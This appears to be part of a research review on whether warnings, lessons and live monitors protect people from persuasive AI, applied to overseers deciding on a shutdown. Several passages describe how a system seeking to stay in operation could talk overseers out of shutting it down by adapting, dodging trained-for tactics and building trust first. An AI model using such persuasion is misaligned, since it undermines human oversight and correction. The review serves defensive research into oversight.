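### Why the warnings did less for shoppers

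A fifth of the books were promoted, so people choosing at random would have picked a promoted one 20% of the time. The persuasive chatbot raised that by about 41 points, to about 61%. A warning that halved this effect would have lowered the figure to about 41%, far below the observed 55.5%.

Chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The warning's true effect could plausibly range from a reduction of about 12 points to a slight increase. Even a 12-point reduction would be only about 30% of what the chatbot added, clearly less than the half that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found. The range does include Orchinik and Rand's result in raw points, a reduction of about a quarter.

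The warned and unwarned shoppers may also have differed from the start, because Salvi and colleagues tested the unwarned group in January and the warned group three weeks later, in a separate study. They planned a sample large enough to detect an effect of about 10 points, so they could easily have missed a smaller one.

Another possible explanation is that warnings change what people think more than what they do. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reviews earlier work and finds that disclosure changes people's opinions of AI-generated content more readily than what they select or share. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared 15 combinations of model and conversation style. The combinations that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behaviour most, so a defence that protects people's attitudes might not protect their behaviour.

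This explanation seems incomplete, though, because preparation may affect some shopping choices. The lesson by Fan and colleagues reduced how often people chose promoted hotels by 15 points, a larger drop than in either of their other scenarios, and the briefing on tactics also seems to have affected decisions. Both results are uncertain. Orchinik and Rand's first experiment could directly test whether preparation affects choices, because it asked people to assign a $100 donation to one of two charities, but they report the result only as part of an average with four opinion questions.

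The shoppers' lack of independent information fits the book study's design better. Someone who discusses zoning with a chatbot already has their own knowledge and experience. The shoppers had thousands of titles to choose from, and the researchers had asked them not to look anything up, so much of what they knew about the alternatives came from the chatbot.

The chatbot exploited this. The tactics most closely linked to its success were adding caveats to its descriptions of the other books and keeping those descriptions flat and perfunctory. The models chose their own tactics in each conversation, so this link may not be causal. But a "Sponsored" label marks only the book that the chatbot praises and doesn't reveal what it has left out about the others. Even a user who fully distrusted the chatbot would have had little other information to go on.

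Shoppers also had little reason to resist. The promoted book was picked at random from the five that best matched their request, so on average it suited them as well as the others. People who had followed the chatbot's advice were about as likely as everyone else to keep their book when offered a dollar instead. Low stakes can't be the full explanation, because participants also lost nothing by changing their opinion about zoning. However, people may feel defeated when they change a political opinion but not when they choose a sponsored novel.

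Finally, the warnings differed in content. Orchinik and Rand told participants that a model may present information selectively, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr told theirs that the chatbot had been instructed to hide its goal. The shoppers learned that the chatbot would promote some products, which people expect from any shop. Some chatbots presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

The end of the experiment supports this explanation. The researchers told everyone in full about the steering and let them reconsider whether to keep the book. The share who kept it fell by 5.0 percentage points in the warned group, about the same as in the unwarned groups. Evidently, people learned something from the full account that mattered to them and that they had not learned from the warning. Researchers could easily test this by giving shoppers Orchinik and Rand's paragraph, but no one appears to have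 done so.

My reading would be beside the point here if overseers resembled only one of these groups, but they have something in common with each.

An overseer has knowledge and responsibilities of their own, like the people in the political experiments, but often depends on the persuader for the facts, like the shoppers. A warning might make the pharmacist suspicious of the ordering system's message about paper forms, but she would not learn from the warning what the message left out.

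### Better judgement or only more resistance

None of the studies of warnings included a chatbot that gave sound, impartial advice, so they can't show whether people who read a warning would still have listened to such advice. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot argued with facts and evidence. Telling people that it was trying to persuade them halved its effect, and they may have been rejecting good points along with slanted ones.

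People could be better at telling honest AI persuasion from dishonest persuasion. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI model. The researchers instructed the model either to argue against the theory or to promote it, with permission to lie. Arguing against the theory was not consistently more persuasive than promoting it, and people rated the model that promoted it as more informative. A warning that made both kinds of conversation equally less persuasive would not help these people tell them apart.

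The lesson by Fan and colleagues allows a rough test, because one chatbot asked for money for a real charity and another asked for money for no cause. If a donation to the charity counts as accepting a sound request and a payment to the other chatbot counts as a false alarm, then discrimination (d′) was 1.16 and the criterion (c) was −0.12 after the history video, compared with 1.14 and +0.07 after the lesson. On these figures, the lesson made people more reluctant to pay either chatbot but no better at telling the requests apart.

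The test is crude because different people talked to each chatbot, and because refusing to give to charity isn't an error in the way that believing a lie is. The groups were also small, so the change in d′ has a margin of error of about ±0.8, which could hide a real improvement.

The amounts people paid are more encouraging. Including people who paid nothing, the average donation to the charity was about $47 after the video and $50 after the lesson, while the average payment to the other chatbot was about $20 after the video and $11 after the lesson. We would expect this pattern if the lesson improved people's judgement. But only 11 people in each group paid the other chatbot, the money was imaginary, and the differences in how much payers gave could easily be due to chance.

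Fan and colleagues also report that people who took the lesson rated the hotel chatbot as more truthful, which they see as a sign of discernment. That interpretation is odd, because this chatbot was steering people towards certain hotels. The researchers concede that the lesson seems to make people more resistant to requests in general, whether manipulative or legitimate.

Training can help people tell things apart when there is a clear right answer. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports that analysts became better at distinguishing real images from AI-generated ones. Such images can contain visible flaws that a course can point out, but a selective argument made entirely of true statements has no equivalent flaw.

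### Minutes, not months

In the political experiments, people read the warning immediately before the chat, and the shoppers could see labels throughout. In the role-play experiment, only a short questionnaire separated the lesson from the conversation. No one appears to have tested whether a warning or lesson still protected people from a persuasive chatbot days or weeks later.

These notices are therefore more like the banners on suspicious emails than a training course. Overseers who saw one before every conversation about a shutdown might soon stop reading it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect that the effect of intent disclosure may weaken as people get used to it, but their participants saw it only once.

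The role-play lesson is more likely to have a lasting effect, because it teaches people something they could remember, but Fan and colleagues did not test this. An older study, cited in *Generative AI Literacy Training*, found that Facebook's tips for spotting false news improved Americans' judgement of news at first but had no lasting effect.

### Help during the conversation

Software can also monitor the conversation and alert people to manipulation as it happens. In the experiment by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, some people received no briefing but saw an alert whenever a separate program detected a manipulative message. They followed 53.7% of the chatbot's steered suggestions, significantly fewer than the 71.7% followed by people with no help. When the alert required a written reply before the conversation could continue, people followed 63.0%, not significantly different from the rate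 with no help. The experiment was too small to show that alerts work better than a briefing.

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested a more detailed version with 488 people who asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden goal. For some participants, labels under the chatbot's messages named each manipulative tactic and explained the hidden incentive behind it. These participants' beliefs moved 78% less towards the chatbot's goal than those of people without the labels. But every participant talked with a manipulative chatbot, so general suspicion could have produced the same result.

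In *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026), 120 participants made decisions such as whom to hire and which fund to invest in, twice with a manipulative model and twice with an honest one. In half of the conditions, a second, weaker model read the conversation and sent the participant private advice.

 This help reduced the manipulative model's success rate from 65.4% to 30.4%, while the honest model's fell by only 8.6 percentage points.

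As with the headlines, greater suspicion alone can produce a smaller fall for honest advice than for manipulative advice. But suspicion could fully explain this result only if people had made the right decision with an honest assistant almost 99% of the time before they had the second model's help. The second model more likely made people more discerning, which none of the warnings or lessons has clearly done.

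The help was least effective in the hiring task, where it had no significant effect on the manipulative model. The second model also too often mistook honest discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for an attempt to steer the decision. An overseer weighing the drawbacks of a shutdown would have much the same kind of discussion.

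## Whether training carries over to a tireless, adaptive persuader

The persuaders in the training studies all worked under limits. A phishing email can't answer questions, the scam callers followed scripts, and most of the chatbots had only one conversation. An AI system that works with an overseer every day could keep bringing up its shutdown for months. It could change its approach after each refusal, use what it knows about the overseer, and possibly read the course that taught the overseer to resist it. No one appears to have tested trained people against a persuader with all of these advantages, but there is evidence about most of them separately.

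### How persuasive AI is now

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with 19 language models. The average conversation lasted nine minutes and moved opinions by about 9 points out of 100. The researchers estimated a shift of 15.9 points for the most persuasive combination of models and methods, and 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at the start.

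A later paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), tested AI against skilled people. In its experiments, participants discussed a policy question by text without being told whether their partner was human. AI moved their opinions by about 13 points, compared with 8.3 for debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, 6.9 for professional canvassers and 4.7 for ordinary members of the public. The debaters had chosen the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win up to £1,000.

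Among people who had opposed the position beforehand, 48% supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a person. An overseer about to shut down a system also starts out opposed to what the system may argue for. But participants faced no consequences for changing a survey answer and had no duty to get the question right.

AI can also influence people's actions. In one experiment from *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, a conversation with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition with their name and email address by 19.7 percentage points. In the contest with canvassers, people who talked with AI gave about 15 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity.

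Paying people for correct answers does not fully protect them from being misled. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), 888 people took a ten-question quiz that paid them for correct answers. Some worked alone, and the rest chatted with a human or a language model that argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. The human persuaders also earned money when they succeeded.

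| Who the quiz taker talked with | Correct when the persuader argued for the right answer | Correct when the persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| A paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

People who worked alone got 70.2% right. The model helped more than the paid humans did when it argued for the truth, and did more harm when it didn't.

### More facts than anyone can check

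The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that AI persuades mainly by supplying a lot of information. Models that concentrated on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models that simply tried to be persuasive. Appeals to moral values moved opinions less than either. Across strategies, each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points.

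The models were less accurate when they were most persuasive. In the most persuasive conditions, they made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which 30%, or six or seven, were inaccurate. Across all conditions, they averaged 5.6 claims per conversation, of which 16%, or about one, were inaccurate.

The false claims were probably a by-product of this approach, not the reason it worked. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. A completely accurate system might therefore be just as hard to resist, and a course on spotting lies would be little help against it.

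The AI's speed matters too. In the 2026 contest, AI made about 37 checkable claims in a typical 14-minute conversation, or one every 23 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues then made it write at the speed and length of the human debaters, it made only about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Slowing the AI also made it seem more human, so the drop in claims may not fully explain the result.

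The pharmacist in the hospital example could check the system's claim about missing insulin forms in five minutes, but 37 such claims would take her about three hours. Her instincts might not tell her which ones to check first, because in the contest, whether people felt lied to had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were false.

### Changing tactics, and avoiding the ones in the course

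Training to resist manipulation usually covers a list of tactics, but a language model can use others. In the petition experiments in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, models that could choose and combine tactics as they went along raised signing by 23.7 percentage points. The best single tactic, helping people plan when and how to act, raised it by 21.2 points, and the weakest, giving information about the issue, raised it by 16.2.

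Being free to choose among tactics therefore adds little when they all work, but judging by the same figures, a persuader also seems to lose little when one stops working. If training blocked all but the weakest of these tactics, the persuader would still have more than two-thirds of its original effect. Which tactics work best also depends on the aim, since information was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst way to get signatures. A shutdown decision involves both a belief about what will happen and an action.

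Some of the tactics that courses warn about may do little to persuade people. Akbulut and colleagues looked for eight manipulative tactics, such as false urgency and appeals to guilt, in conversations about public policy with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. At least one appeared in 30.3% of the model's messages when they told it to use such tactics, and in 8.8% when they gave it only a goal and told it not to deceive anyone. Participants changed their beliefs and behaviour about equally often in both cases. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion, although the model may have used them when someone was already resisting.

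A model that knew its overseers had been trained to spot guilt, fear and urgency could avoid those tactics and apparently lose very little persuasive power. The bookselling chatbot that hid its sales aim also stayed effective.

A list of warning signs loses its value once the persuader has seen it, because the persuader can leave those signs out. But a rule that the pharmacist must phone a ward before acting on a claim about that ward still works if the system has read it. The system might persuade her that a call would waste time, but it can't control what the nurse tells her. No one appears to have compared these two kinds of lesson against a persuader that had seen the course.

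### Adjusting to the answers and to the person

Being able to respond gives AI an advantage over a fixed text. In the 2025 experiments, a conversation with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. Conversations were also longer and could contain more facts, so adaptation explains only part of this difference, and the experiments can't show how much.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested adaptation more directly. They trained a second model to predict which reply would change a person's mind most, given the conversation so far, and used it to choose from at least 12 candidates at each turn. This added 2.3 points to the effect of freely available models. One small model improved from about 6 points to 9, matching a much larger commercial model. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points.

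Models can also learn persuasion by trial and error. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) built practice environments from records of people persuading one another, and found that training made even small models significantly more persuasive in those environments. Together these results suggest that anyone who wants a more persuasive model can build one cheaply, but not that models will adapt perfectly to each listener.

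Personal tailoring made little difference in the political experiments but a large difference in phishing. In the political experiments, giving the model information about the participant added only 0.43 points on average, and no method of doing so added more than one point. For *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent simulated phishing emails to about 7,700 people at a university. Generic emails got clicks from 3.9% of recipients. Emails that AI tailored using web searches, for about three cents each, got clicks from 10.0%, and emails that people tailored by hand got clicks from 24.2%.

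A much smaller experiment found no gap between AI and human experts. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, report click rates of 12% in a control group, 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for fully automated emails and 56% for AI with human help. With 101 participants in four groups, the true difference between AI and the experts could be more than 25 percentage points in either direction. The university trial is stronger evidence about the size of the gap, but it may understate what AI can do because Czybik and colleagues used only freely available models and the first five search results for each person.

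Tailoring probably helps phishing more than political argument because it makes a false story fit the recipient's life, and a political argument doesn't need to pass as a message from a colleague. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 American workers to judge AI-written phishing emails that contained increasing amounts of detail about their own jobs. With each of the three increases in detail, the odds that people said they would click rose by 28%. But details that were wrong, vague or unsuited to an email made people suspicious.

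The participants knew that all the emails were fake, so the survey can't show how many would have clicked at work. But it suggests why an AI system inside an organisation could be harder to resist than an outside attacker. The ordering system already has data on which wards are short of staff and who is on duty, so it would rarely get such details wrong. When emails had more detail, people who would not click were also less likely to report them and more likely to delete them, which would leave their colleagues without a warning.

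BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where some of the university trial's authors work, advises organisations to include personalised attacks in awareness training and to assume that such attacks will still compromise some accounts.

### What repetition does

A small chance of failure becomes a large one if the persuader can keep trying. Suppose that a person gives in to any single attempt with probability p. The chance of resisting one attempt is 1 − p, and if the attempts are independent, the chance of resisting all n of them is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance of giving in at least once is therefore:

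1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 12%, close to the average click rate of 12.5% that Hydari and colleagues found at their university, 64% of people would fail at least once in eight attempts, and 98% in thirty. If training lowered p by 1.7 percentage points, the reduction seen in the hospital phishing trial, p would be 10.3% and the figures would be 58% and 96%.

On these assumptions, an untrained person gives in on about the eighth attempt on average and a trained person on about the tenth. To keep the chance of failure below 10% over thirty attempts, training would have to cut the chance of giving in on each attempt by 97%, to 0.35%. No lesson in any of the phishing trials came close to that reduction.

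Real attempts are not independent, though. The last two rows of the table show how much this matters if everyone starts with a 12% chance of failure, which then changes by a tenth of its current value with each attempt.

| Assumption | Failed after 8 attempts | Failed after 30 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone fails 12% of the time | 64% | 98% |
| Everyone fails 10.3% of the time | 58% | 96% |
| Half of people fail 4% of the time and half 20% | 56% | 85% |
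| The target learns, and the chance falls by a tenth each time | 51% | 70% |
| The persuader learns, and the chance rises by a tenth each time | 78% | Over 99% |

Fewer people fail at least once than the formula predicts, because some people are easier to fool than others. The easily fooled fail early, so those who have not yet failed are mostly harder to fool. The hospital trial fits this pattern. With an average failure rate of nearly 13% per email, the formula predicts that about two-thirds of employees would have clicked at least once after eight months, but 56% did. Even so, a careful overseer who fails only 4% of the time has a 71% chance of failing at least once in thirty attempts.

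Differences between messages, by contrast, raise the total slightly. Four attempts that each fool 2% of people and four that each fool 22% also average 12%, but together they fool 66% of people instead of 64%. The effect grows if the persuader can find out which kind of message works best and send only that kind.

There is some evidence that people learn. In the quiz experiment, Claude's advantage over human persuaders started at about 13 percentage points and shrank by about one point with each question. Liu and colleagues found that this happened because people followed Claude less and less when it argued for the wrong answer, but about as often as before when it was right. After people confidently rejected one of its wrong answers, their agreement with its later advice dropped from 72.6% to 60.5%. A second model, DeepSeek v3, showed the same pattern.

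This is one of the more hopeful findings in the field, because people apparently became more discerning without any training. However, the researchers assigned the model to right and wrong answers at random, so it could not choose to deceive only when the quiz taker was unlikely to know the answer. A system trying to stay in operation could make that choice, and could also build trust beforehand with months of accurate reports.

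The formula also treats one failure as final, which is a weakness in a model of oversight. That assumption is reasonable for a stolen password, but an overseer who wrongly leaves a system running tonight can usually shut it down tomorrow, unless the harm happens in between. Thirty messages in one conversation also don't count as thirty separate attempts, since someone who has found good reasons to refuse the first request can use them again.

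### Protection beyond the lesson

If nobody can predict what a system will argue, training has to protect people against arguments it did not cover. Inoculation researchers call this cross-protection when it extends from one topic to another. In *Inoculation's Efficacy With Young Adults' Risky Behaviors* (2012), Kimberly Parker, Bobi Ivanov and Josh Compton tested it with students. A message that prepared the students for arguments against using condoms also helped protect their attitudes about binge drinking, which it had not addressed.

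That is encouraging, but the two topics are similar. Both involve health risks that students face in the same social settings, and someone reminded of one kind of peer pressure may easily think of the other. Overseers would need training that carries over between less similar cases. For example, a lesson on false claims about patient safety would have to help them resist an accurate but one-sided account of the downsides of a shutdown.

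Evidence from the earlier experiments is mixed. McGuire's refutations helped against new arguments only after a delay. The rule for checking experts carried over to new advertisements, and the warning about a different scam had a longer-lasting effect than the one about the same scam. Phishing lessons did not seem to help even when the next email used the same cues.

The role-play lesson by Fan and colleagues also had to transfer to new situations. Its example of persuasion was about weight loss, while the chatbots that followed asked for money or promoted hotels. The lesson's benefit with these chatbots was modest and uncertain.

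Lessons seem to transfer best when they teach people to do something that doesn't depend on the topic, such as checking whether an expert is genuine, but there are too few studies to be sure. In all of these studies, the researchers also picked the untrained topic or tactic in advance. A persuader that looks for gaps would choose whatever the training protects least, so average results on new material probably overstate how well training would work against such a persuader.

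### Reasons for hope

The general warning that Orchinik and Rand tested didn't mention any topic, and it reduced persuasion across a range of political issues. A persuader can't easily get around such a warning by changing the subject, because the warning applies to everything the persuader writes.

Knowing the subject helps a little. In the 2026 contest, AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. Overseers should know far more about their systems than the average participant knew about British policy.

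Outside paid experiments, people often don't engage with a persuasive chatbot. In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) invited Reddit users who had posted abusive comments to talk with chatbots that encouraged them to behave better. Only 12% responded. Many of the conversations were thoughtful, but participants did not post significantly less abuse over the next month than a control group. The chatbots used models from 2023 and 2024, and a habit of insulting strangers may be harder to change than a single decision about a shutdown.

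The effects of a conversation also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the average effect of talking with AI had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points. If a decision can wait, an overseer could take a break from the system before making it.

Perhaps most important, overseers have powers that participants in these experiments lacked. They can end the conversation, ask a colleague to take over, or shut the system down before reading its objections. Their employer can also limit how much the system writes. Limiting AI to human speed and length reduced its effect by about 30% without training anyone. Such a limit would keep working after overseers had forgotten their training.

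### Reasons for doubt

An overseer can't always avoid the persuader. Reddit users could ignore an invitation, but the pharmacist can't ignore the system's reports without neglecting her job, and each report gives the system another chance to persuade her.

Daily contact could also prevent persuasion from wearing off. Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations as an open question, because such conversations could sustain the effect or add to it. People might instead grow tired of the same arguments, as the quiz takers seemed to. The quiz had only ten questions, so it can't show what would happen over several months.

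Learning from experience requires feedback, and people who are successfully manipulated seldom get any. A quiz taker who knows the right answer can see that the model is wrong. But if the pharmacist leaves the system on because of a one-sided argument and nothing goes wrong that night, she may conclude that the argument was good and trust the next one more.

A persuader also may not need to change an overseer's mind. In the petition experiments, AI increased signing mainly among people who already supported the cause. An overseer who hopes a shutdown will prove unnecessary may need only a respectable reason to wait, and training people to resist unwelcome arguments doesn't prepare them to question an argument they want to believe.

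A model's success at persuading people in one setting is a poor guide to its success in another. Akbulut and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment on investments, public policy and health supplements with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. The model was most effective on investments and least effective on health, where it sometimes did no better than a set of information cards. Results in India also differed from those in the other two countries on most measures. If persuasion varies this much between topics and countries, we can't use experiments on political opinions to predict how often an engineer or a pharmacist would give in.

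On balance, the evidence suggests that a recent warning would make an overseer harder to persuade in a first conversation, but that this advantage would shrink if the system could keep trying. Nobody has measured how fast it would shrink.

### The experiment nobody has run

Several studies contain some of what a proper test would need.

| Study | Prepared people beforehand | Persuader could respond | Lasted weeks or longer | Included honest advice or messages |
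|---|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE's elicitation trial | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Orchinik and Rand | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Fan and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | In part |
| Liu and colleagues | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Wachowiak and colleagues | No, but gave help during the chat | Yes | No | Yes |

None of these studies included a persuader that adapted to the training. In a fuller experiment, researchers could hire people for eight weeks to supervise an AI system doing simulated work, such as ordering hospital supplies. Several times a week, a fault would appear and they would have to decide whether to stop the system. Their pay would depend on stopping it when it was dangerous and leaving it on when a shutdown would do more harm.

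The system would sometimes object. Some objections would be justified, like the warning about missing insulin, and others would be misleading. Overseers could check most claims, but this would take time they could otherwise spend on paid work. The researchers would know which decisions were right, so they could measure both how well overseers told justified objections from misleading ones and how suspicious they were in general.

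Half of the overseers would take a course with practice and feedback, and the other half would spend the same time on an unrelated safety course. Within each half, some would face a system that always used the same few arguments, and others would face one that could read the course materials and its own past conversations with that overseer. If training helped against the fixed system but not the adaptive one, it would have taught people little more than how to recognise particular arguments. Results from the last weeks would show whether the benefit lasted through repeated contact with the system.

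Another group could receive no training and instead follow a strict procedure, such as stopping the system before reading its objections. This would show whether training adds anything to a simple rule.

Such an experiment would not need to be very large. If each overseer judged 20 sound objections and 20 manipulative ones, and people's true d′ scores had a standard deviation of 0.5, about 75 people per group would give a good chance of detecting an improvement of 0.3 in d′. A more realistic test would include fewer manipulative objections. If only 5 of the 40 objections were manipulative, each group would need roughly 110 people.

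The experiment would also be risky, because its adaptive system would learn how to defeat safety training. The researchers who ran the 2026 contest released only 24 example conversations, partly because transcripts marked with how far each person's opinion moved could help someone train a more persuasive model. Transcripts showing how a system talked trained overseers out of a shutdown would need at least as much protection.
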